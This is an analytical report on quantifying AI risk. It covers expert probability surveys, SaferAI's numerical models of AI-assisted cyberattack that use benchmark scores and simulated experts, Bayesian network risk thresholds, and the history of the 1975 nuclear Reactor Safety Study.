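An outcome counts as "catastrophic" here if it kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion in financial losses, or does comparable but less tangible harm, such as a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy". A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output, and no government would consider it equivalent to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

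The financial threshold is low compared with losses from ordinary crime. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even if AI progress is slow. Five years of such losses would exceed $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only part of them. An expert who added up losses over the whole period would therefore give a much higher probability than one who imagined a single disaster.

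A comparison with LEAP also suggests that the Delphi figures are high. LEAP's experts thought that if their smaller disaster happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. Combined with the 62% above, this gives about a 16% chance of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by then. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold was a million deaths. The intangible harms explain some of the difference. Another reason is that LEAP reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%. The Delphi experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe.

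Selection probably explains some of it too. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that each person rated only their own specialities. They also acknowledge that their participants did not have proven records as forecasters.

Only nine participants worked at frontier developers, the companies that governments usually ask about AI risk. They made up 4% of those who gave an employer, while 45% were at universities. Participants may have had other interests in the results. A researcher on AI risk may find it easier to get funding if the risk seems large, and the study's long list of authors, many of whom were also participants, includes people from companies that sell AI insurance or governance software. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the results. The data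 are public, so anyone can check the averages, but the answers are anonymous, so outsiders will not be able to tell in 2030 which experts were right.

### Adding up 24 risks

Estimates for separate risks should also make sense together. Suppose each of the 24 had exactly the 5% chance that was the minimum with mitigations, and all were independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe by September 2030 would be

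1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

If the 24 risks were independent, the business-as-usual minimums of 10% for 18 risks and 5% for the other six would imply an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this joint probability and that catastrophes are probably correlated. Few of the experts would probably have given such a high figure if asked directly.

Correlation between the risks can greatly change the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI development goes badly wrong. If it does, each of the 24 catastrophes has a 50% chance, and otherwise none can happen. Each risk still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%, compared with 71% if the risks were independent. The expected number of catastrophes is 1.2 in both cases, because about 12 happen together when AI development goes wrong.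 For a government, a 10% chance of about 12 simultaneous disasters may be worse than a 71% chance of at least one, usually one or two.

Overlap between categories has a different effect because it counts the same disaster more than once. According to the study, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Other categories, such as competition between developers and failures of governance, are better described as causes of catastrophe than as kinds of it. If the 24 labels covered only six separate and independent dangers, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, and the expected number would fall to 0.3.

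Without information about correlation and overlap, the figures show only that the total chance of a catastrophe with mitigations is between 12%, the highest single estimate, and 100%. One more question, asking each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe of any kind, would have narrowed this range a lot. It would also have shown the experts what their separate answers implied, and some would probably have lowered their estimates.

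### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They see three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic, and think all three fail.

A forecaster can estimate a risk from past cases, as a car insurer does from the records of similar drivers. This requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but neither provides much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

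Even plentiful data can be little help in estimating the probability of extreme events. titotal gives the example of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years. But if the line fitted to the death tolls curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

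A forecaster can also rely on theory. Scientists have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can estimate the risk by combining records of small impacts with the physics of larger ones. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on a forecaster's track record. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that no practical record could show whether someone overestimates very rare events.

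They also see reasons to expect overestimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then work among others who believe the same. Some common scoring rules give an infinite penalty for calling something impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. They argue that a government that restricts the release of AI models burdens particular people and owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A number that the forecaster cannot explain is a poor justification. They credit the 2022 tournament with publishing its participants' reasoning, but say that officials should ignore surveys that report only researchers' average answers. They do support forecasts of benchmark results and economic effects, because these can be checked.

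### How many forecasts it takes

Narayanan and Kapoor's scoring argument, the most technical part of their case, is too pessimistic. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know every probability, but G never gives a figure below 1%. The question is how many forecasts F would need to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

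They estimate about a trillion with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so F's average advantage is tiny compared with the effect of luck on their scores.

But in this example, F and G answer different questions, so much of the luck is in who got the more predictable ones. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99 out of 100 and luck on those cancels out. With *m* for F's average advantage per question and *s* for the standard deviation of the gap between their scores, the number of questions needed is about

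*N* = (1.645 *s* / *m*)²

where 1.645 corresponds to a 95% chance. Let *e* be G's minimum, here 0.01. Under the Brier score, *m* is *e*³/3 and *s*² is close to *e*⁴/3, so *N* is about 8.1/*e*², or 81,000. The logarithmic score needs about 110,000.

But a test of rare-event forecasting would include few questions about likely events. If every true probability is under 1%, F and G differ on every question, and *N* falls to about 8.1/*e*, or 810. With the logarithmic score, *N* is about 1,100. In 1,000 such questions, about five of the events would happen, while G's forecasts imply ten, a difference big enough to notice.

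Larger errors are even easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance with one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance. If a forecaster habitually gave 1% to one-in-a-million events, about 300 independent questions would expose the habit. If each event really had a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the 300 happened.

A government could therefore test forecasters on rare events by asking them about a thousand unlikely events that might happen in the coming year, such as a particular power station shutting down after a cyberattack. The questions would have to be fairly independent, since one large attack could otherwise determine the answers to dozens of them. The tournament's 38 scored forecasts were far too few for such a test.

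The test would still miss someone who judges the risk from power stations well and overestimates only the risk from AI. The lack of a reference class is therefore the more serious problem, and no scoring rule can fix it. This problem matters much less for cyberattacks and epidemics, which have happened before.

### What refusing to give a number leaves out

Molly Hickman, who had moved from the Forecasting Research Institute to the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. Both employers produce forecasts, so Hickman had a professional interest in defending forecasting. Hickman argued that people who reject probabilities still make claims about the future, only in vaguer words. For instance, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asked by how much. The question is fair because their claim also lacks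 a reference class.

Hickman also valued seeing estimates change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Commentators' articles from those weeks were much harder to combine into a single view. But invasions have happened many times before, so this success is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable.

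Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, including one of Hickman's. Hickman imagined a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic raises the estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because even if such an attack always came before extinction, the new estimate could be at most one in a million divided by 1%, which is one in 10,000. Nobody could have found this error if Hickman had written "negligible" and "very low" instead of giving numbers.

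A government that refuses to estimate a risk still makes decisions that imply an estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule would cut the yearly chance of extinction from AI by a tenth, and that officials count extinction as a loss of $100 trillion, which is surely too little. If the rule costs $100 million a year, it is worthwhile when the yearly chance is above 0.001%. An official who rejects the rule as too expensive is in effect assuming that the chance is lower.

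By the same calculation, whether the disagreement between forecasters matters depends on what the rule costs. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3% comes to about 0.04% a year and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.005%. Both medians support the $100 million rule. If the rule cost $1 billion a year, it would need a chance above 0.01%, so only the experts' figure would support it, and neither figure would support it at $10 billion a year.

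The value placed on preventing extinction matters as much as its probability. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations could multiply the $100 trillion by a million, and then even a minute risk would justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. They recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. That is sensible for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks. But it doesn't help an official decide on an expensive measure that makes sense only if the risk is real, and rejecting every such measure amounts to assuming that the risk is close to zero.

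## Numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattack

A risk model breaks a harm into parts that experts can estimate separately, then calculates the total from their estimates. The fullest published attempt to do this for AI is a set of nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, released in December 2025 by the research organisation SaferAI. Each model uses an AI system's scores on hacking tests to calculate an expected loss in dollars per year. In their system cards, developers go from test scores to a word such as "low" without calculating an expected loss.

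### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's method in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a kind of attack. The categories allow about 560 combinations, and SaferAI kept nine, from amateurs sending phishing emails to state spies stealing secrets.
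2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Set a baseline by estimating every factor for a world in which attackers have no useful AI.
4. Pick a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, to go with each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on that benchmark.
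6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, which makes many random draws from the experts' ranges and calculates the loss each time.

The central calculation is a multiplication. Here it is with invented figures:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
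| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $96 million |

The loss nearly doubles because attempts rise by a factor of 1.2 and the success rate by 1.6, and 1.2 × 1.6 = 1.92. SaferAI calculates each factor's share of the increase by comparing the logarithms of these multipliers. The higher success rate accounts for 72% and the extra attempts for 28%. An official with a limited budget should therefore probably look first at whatever is making the attacks succeed.

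SaferAI also calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying probabilities. It treats an attack as a chain of up to 14 kinds of step, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assumes that the attacker must complete every step. If an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. Multiplying the steps magnifies the effect of modest help from AI, and it also magnifies a modest error that experts repeat at every step.

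The baseline is hard to get right because criminals don't publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet or never notice an attack. One specialist reviewed each of SaferAI's baselines. To check whether such a review would catch mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model, and the reviewer objected to all three. But SaferAI had warned him that the model might contain false values, and some of the changes were large, including a cut from 90% to 25%. He called an estimate that SaferAI had raised from 50% to 85% "a little high" and suggested 60%. Reviewers who get no warning might well miss smaller errors.

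### Linking test scores to crime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for an AI to find, exploit or repair. For each factor, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. They imagined that each task in turn was the hardest an AI could reliably solve, then estimated the factor for criminals with full access to that AI.

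This lets anyone assess a new model's risk by running the benchmark and looking up the matching estimate, without consulting the experts again. That would be useful to governments because developers release new models so often.

Only the experts' judgement connects an AI's benchmark score to real-world crime, which is the models' weak point. There are no data on how much more often ransomware attacks succeed when an AI can solve a particular puzzle. Neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people, although several of the nine scenarios depend on it. SaferAI's phishing model therefore has to rely on how well an AI handles code to estimate how well it can fool an office worker.

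### How the experts made their estimates

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They followed a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate).

Each expert first studied the model and answered alone. For every estimate, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. They discussed the results in an online workshop run by superforecasters, then revised their answers alone. SaferAI combined the revised answers without requiring the group to agree.

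Experts make their first estimates before the discussion so that a confident speaker doesn't set everyone's starting point. The discussion can then reveal that an expert has misread a question. Revising alone afterwards makes it easier for experts to ignore the group when its arguments are bad.

The work was slow because each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Some answers also suggested carelessness or fatigue. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of difficulty.

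SaferAI also checked whether experts reported more uncertainty when they disagreed with the group. The correlation between disagreement and uncertainty averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were about as confident when their estimates were far from their colleagues' as when they were close. This is a reason to want better evidence of which experts deserve trust, though a lone dissenter is sometimes right.

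### How far one expert can move the answer

SaferAI gives all its experts equal weight. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values.

If five experts in the invented example put the chance of success with AI at 6%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 10%, the average is 8%, which gives the loss of $96 million. If the last expert says 30% instead, the average rises to 12% and the loss rises by half, to $144 million. The median is 8% in both cases.

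Estimates of damage can change the result even more than estimates of probability, because damage has no upper limit while a probability cannot exceed 100%. If the experts agree on everything else but one of them thinks a successful attack would cost $10 million instead of $1 million, the expected loss rises from $96 million to $269 million. Murray and colleagues found the same weakness in their real data, where the nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The disagreement over quantities grew with the difficulty of the task.

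The simulation also has to combine the experts' uncertainty about each factor. Suppose the 90% range for each of the four factors runs from half its best guess to double. If all four were double, the loss would be 16 times higher, or $1.5 billion, and if all four were half, it would be one-sixteenth as large, or $6 million. If the errors are independent, all four are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, and the 90% range for the total loss is roughly $24 million to $384 million. If the errors are fully correlated, perhaps because everyone has misjudged AI in general, the range widens to the full $6 million to $1.5 billion.

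### Cooke's method of weighting experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative to weighting experts equally. The organisers include some questions that the experts can't answer with certainty but whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For example, a cybersecurity panel might have to estimate how many ransomware complaints the police in a particular country received last year. Experts who do well on these questions get more weight on the questions that nobody can answer yet.

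Suppose two experts each give a 90% range for ten such questions. The first expert's ranges contain the right answer nine times, and the second's only five times. In a simplified version of the method, each expert's weight is the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly. That chance is 65% for the first and 0.16% for the second, so the first gets about 400 times as much weight. If the first estimates that 8% of AI-assisted attacks succeed and the second estimates 20%, weighting them equally gives 14% and an expected loss of $168 million in the invented example. Cooke's weights give about 8% and an expected loss of about $96 million.

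The full method uses more detail about where the answers fall. It also rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

Luck can greatly affect a score based on only ten questions. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right, and would then lose most of their weight. An overconfident expert whose ranges contain the true value 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine right.

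There is decent evidence that Cooke's method helps, though it comes from a test he helped run. He and Abigail Colson applied the method to 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They set the weights using 80% of the known-answer questions in each study and scored the result on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that combined calibration with precision. The gain came from precision, as the forecasts using Cooke's weights were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated.

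SaferAI's nine experts were already making 50 estimates each. Ten more, about last year's crime figures, would have taken little extra time and would have shown which experts were badly overconfident, though good answers about those figures would not guarantee good estimates about an AI that does not exist yet.

### Language models as experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the human panel with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five security specialists with different backgrounds. SaferAI did this to reduce costs, because modelling nine scenarios takes thousands of estimates and few people know both AI and cybercrime well. One human specialist checked all of Claude's estimates for implausible values.

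SaferAI ran the ransomware model with estimates from both human experts and simulated ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so in some cases the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

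Some of the simulated answers were also illogical, giving a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task even though, under the instructions, it could solve all the easier ones too. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, which is unsurprising because one language model generated the answers for all five.

Independence is a further problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, warns of circularity when language models estimate the dangers of language models. Nobody has shown that Claude's answers were slanted, but a government that used this method should at least compare estimates from several developers' models.

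### What SaferAI found

SaferAI calculated the risk for two levels of AI capability. The first was the best available in October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that could solve both benchmarks completely.

At the first level, AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Expected losses were higher still at the second level. The main factor behind the increases varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, which is weak evidence against the common view that its main danger is turning novices into experts.

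In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. Part of the explanation is plausible. Skilled attackers may waste time on an AI's mistakes. But part of it is a flaw in the simulation. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculates the average from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

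average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anything from zero to $20 million, with an average of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI would raise the most likely damage to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million, so the average falls to about $1.2 million. The modelled damage has fallen by 70%, even though the expert's estimate was meant to show attacks getting worse. Murray and colleagues noticed that their simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

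They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. That seems fair for the ransomware model but somewhat generous for the other eight, because a flaw that can turn an increase into a decrease can also change which risk looks most urgent.

The results for the AI of 2025 are also out of date, since newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos are much better at hacking. The second level is probably a better guide to 2026, but the human experts were least certain about it.

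### What the models leave out

The models assume that defenders do not react. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which may be true for small businesses but is less obviously true for banks. In the invented example, if companies used AI to bring the attack success rate back down to 5%, the yearly loss would be $60 million instead of $96 million.

SaferAI also assumed that every attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. If safeguards kept half of the 100 groups from getting any help, the loss would be $73 million. SaferAI left safeguards out because people keep finding ways around them, but as a result its models can't be used to estimate how much one weak safeguard mattered, which was the question in the dispute over Fable 5.

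The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. SaferAI compares a world with AI to a world without it, which is little help in estimating the effect of allowing one new model. Suppose criminals would cause losses of $50 million a year without AI, $90 million with the models they already have, and $96 million with the new one. Allowing the new model adds $6 million, but a comparison with no AI gives $46 million. There is still a good argument for making that comparison as well, because small increases add up. If ten models in a row each raise the loss by 7%, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they nearly double the loss.

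Another gap is that the experts gave ranges for average losses, which poorly capture rare disasters, such as an attack that happens once in 50 years and costs more than all the others combined. SaferAI suggests modelling such events separately and reporting the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

Nine scenarios also cannot be added up to a total for all cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an estimate of the total, which is that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If AI makes cybercrime 10% worse, the extra harm is $50 billion a year on the first figure and $1.7 billion on the second, a thirtyfold difference due entirely to the choice of baseline.

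Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for one restricted to trusted customers, and possibly higher for one anyone can download. This is a sensible way to include access, but the values are so far the researchers' guesses.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

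*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks to judge whether AI has raised cyber risk beyond what society should tolerate. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, such as the quality of AI-written phishing emails, the strength of email filters and the number of attacks. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states, and the links determine how evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

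The Berkeley group uses phishing as its example. One industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. AI may or may not be the reason. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that an agency starts with a 20% belief that AI has greatly increased phishing. It thinks a jump like this would have a 60% chance of happening if AI had done so, and a 20% chance otherwise. After seeing the jump, it should raise its belief to

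(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

Suppose also that the chance of having crossed the intolerable limit is 40% if AI has greatly increased phishing and 5% if it has not. The new evidence then raises the overall chance of having crossed the limit from 12% to 20%. The agency can see which assumption produced the change and can also work backwards from a crossed limit to its most likely cause.

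SaferAI also represents its models as Bayesian networks, but they are simpler and run in one direction, from a test score to a loss. The Berkeley version can include defences and several kinds of evidence at once, so it needs many more estimates. A variable that depends on five others, each with three possible states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 243 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Some of the evidence comes from security companies, which may exaggerate threats to sell protection.

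A few developers have included a number in their thresholds. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. In a 2023 trial version of its framework, OpenAI suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and the Berkeley group could not find out why.

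SaferAI's approach is currently more useful to governments than the Berkeley approach because it has produced estimates that others can dispute factor by factor. The Berkeley approach will become more attractive if governments start collecting good data on AI-assisted attacks. Neither approach can determine how much risk a government should accept.

### Testing the models and deciding who runs them

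People who developed these two methods wrote much of the September workshop paper, but they acknowledge that risk models are hard to check. Engineers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there have been no AI catastrophes to compare an AI risk model with.

Researchers can test parts of a model by running a randomised trial in which some novice hackers get an AI and others don't, then comparing the result with the model's estimate for the step tested. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before such trials. One of its models already forecasts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. Security companies should be able to see this increase. If they don't, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong.

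Officials can also compare several models of the same risk. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly loss but both show that better email filters would help more than a ban on downloading AI models, which may be all an official needs to know. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or the same tests. Many current models also treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Accounting for these relationships gets complicated quickly, because ten factors have 45 pairs that could be related.

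The shortage of suitable experts limits all of this. Workshop participants suggested that superforecasters could fill some of the gap, but doubted whether they could judge technical questions about a single step of an attack. Language models are cheaper, but policymakers may not accept their estimates even if they prove accurate.

Some participants thought developers should produce the first version of the models and outside evaluators should challenge it with their own information. There was support for sharing the main conclusions widely and the sensitive details only with trusted bodies, and for legally protecting companies that report a danger before they have fixed it. Participants warned that an organisation should not audit a developer's model that it was paid to help with.

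One drawback of leaving the first version to developers is that they have no special knowledge of the number of attackers or the damage attackers do, which were the subjects of the widest disagreements in SaferAI's human panel. A developer could also choose a low baseline, and a small change in the baseline can affect the risk estimate more than all of the developer's test results. It would probably be better for a government security agency to set the baseline and for developers to supply the test results.

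Someone also has to keep a model current. Participants generally preferred updating after important events, such as the appearance of a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack, to updating only on a fixed schedule. Some liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares models from many independent groups, but noted that governments have pressured it to draw cautious conclusions. AI developers and the countries that host them would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates.

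### Why biological risk is harder to model

SaferAI intends its method for all four risks that the EU code requires companies to model, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Cybercrime happens every day, so there are victims to survey, losses to count and a shared catalogue of the steps attackers take. According to the workshop paper, biological weapons have no equivalent catalogue.

Biological attacks are also very rare, so the baseline is uncertain. Thirty years without a major attack would be consistent with a yearly chance of up to about 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. That range includes both risks a government could accept and risks that would justify drastic action.

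People who understand both AI and pathogens are also harder to find than people who understand AI and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity specialists tend to know something about AI, since both fields are about software.

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their formula to biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold. They still found the attempt useful for identifying missing evidence. Some of it would be expensive but possible to get, such as results from trials of whether novices do better in a laboratory with an AI's help. It is much harder to find out how many people would try to make a weapon if they could, and the expected harm is proportional to that number.

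## The 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400, which estimated how likely a nuclear power plant was to have a serious accident and how many people would die. At the time, no commercial plant in the country had ever released a significant amount of radioactivity. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk of a complex machine. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The analysts had much better data than anyone has for AI, but their sponsor wanted a reassuring answer and the report's summary was misleading.

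### A regulator that promoted nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which began the study, both regulated and promoted nuclear power. The officials who judged whether reactors were safe therefore worked for an agency that also wanted more reactors built.

The AEC had been trying to counter the impression left by a 1957 report from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Congress had requested it while preparing the Price-Anderson Act, a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Brookhaven calculated that an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The AEC's only estimate of the probability came from a poll of experts, who guessed about one in a million per reactor per year. In a 1965 update, which the AEC did not publish, the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger.

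*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes early attempts to calculate the probability of a major reactor accident. One contractor, using very limited data, could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another method gave a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year. The AEC's regulatory staff found these numbers useless.

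Until 1966, experts had relied on a reactor's containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. They then realised that molten fuel from the newer, larger reactors might break through it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could no longer argue that a disaster was impossible, only that it was very unlikely. By 1972 the AEC was also losing court cases, and Congress was considering breaking it up.

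That March the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new study. The agency's technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The general manager hoped the study would bury the Brookhaven report. James Ramey, an influential commissioner, feared it would backfire and said of the possible results, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Ramey also added a section comparing nuclear accidents with everyday risks such as driving and flying.

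In May 1973 Rasmussen told the commissioners that the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences was roughly one in a million, and Ramey finally agreed to the full study. Rasmussen had done little of the detailed analysis by then. Four months later he told Congress that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) before Rasmussen finished the study. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation and the study, while another agency took over the promotion of nuclear power. Rasmussen had reported directly to the AEC's commissioners instead of to its regulatory staff, which gave him some independence. But the team worked mainly at AEC headquarters, and an AEC official, Saul Levine, ran the study from day to day.

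### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooling pipe at a reactor has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking each year. Either of the reactor's two emergency cooling systems can stop the fuel from melting, but each fails one time in 100 when needed.

| First system | Second system | Chance per year | Result |
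|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | about 1 in 1,000 | fuel stays cool |
| fails | works | about 1 in 100,000 | fuel stays cool |
| fails | fails | 1 in 10 million | fuel melts |

The last figure comes from multiplying the three probabilities:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and engineers can use one to calculate the one-in-100 figure. Suppose a cooling system fails if its pump does not start (0.4%), a valve sticks (0.3%) or it loses electric power (0.3%). Any one of these is enough, so engineers join them with an "or" gate, and the chance that the system fails is close to the sum of the three probabilities, 1%. If the system had two pumps and needed only one, both would have to fail. Engineers would join the pumps with an "and" gate and, if the pumps fail independently, multiply their probabilities of failure.

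Analysts can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by using records of how its component parts fail. Nobody had records of emergency cooling systems failing after a pipe break, but there were records of pumps and valves failing, often from other industries.

### When failures share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. If the two cooling systems in the example share a power supply, the chance that both fail is about 0.3% instead of 0.01%, even though each system alone is as reliable as before. The yearly chance of a melt is then 30 times higher, rising from one in 10 million to about one in 330,000.

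A shared cause of failure also leaves engineers with fewer near misses to learn from. If the two systems are independent, the second prevents about 99 meltdowns for every one that happens. If they share a power supply, it prevents only about two.

Ignoring shared causes of failure can produce absurdly low estimates. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion, an estimate Hanauer called "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, and General Electric's estimate could be right only if that kind of fault were almost impossible.

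In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Builders had violated rules on keeping the systems' cables apart. Workers improvised a supply of cooling water and saved the reactor.

### What the study found

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at one in 20,000 a year. With the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, the yearly chance of at least one melt would be one in 200. Most melts would probably kill nobody and cause less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The team calculated the consequences for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population, with these results for deaths soon after an accident:

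| Early deaths | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300, the largest number calculated | about 1 in a billion |

The team thought that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five, and its estimates of deaths by a factor of four. The study had nearly all the parts of a complete risk estimate.

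The executive summary, which far more people read than the full report, compared these results with other dangers. It put an American's yearly chance of dying at one in 4,000 from motor vehicles, one in 2 million from lightning and one in 5 billion from accidents at 100 reactors. It also estimated that a reactor accident that killed at least 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that killed that many.

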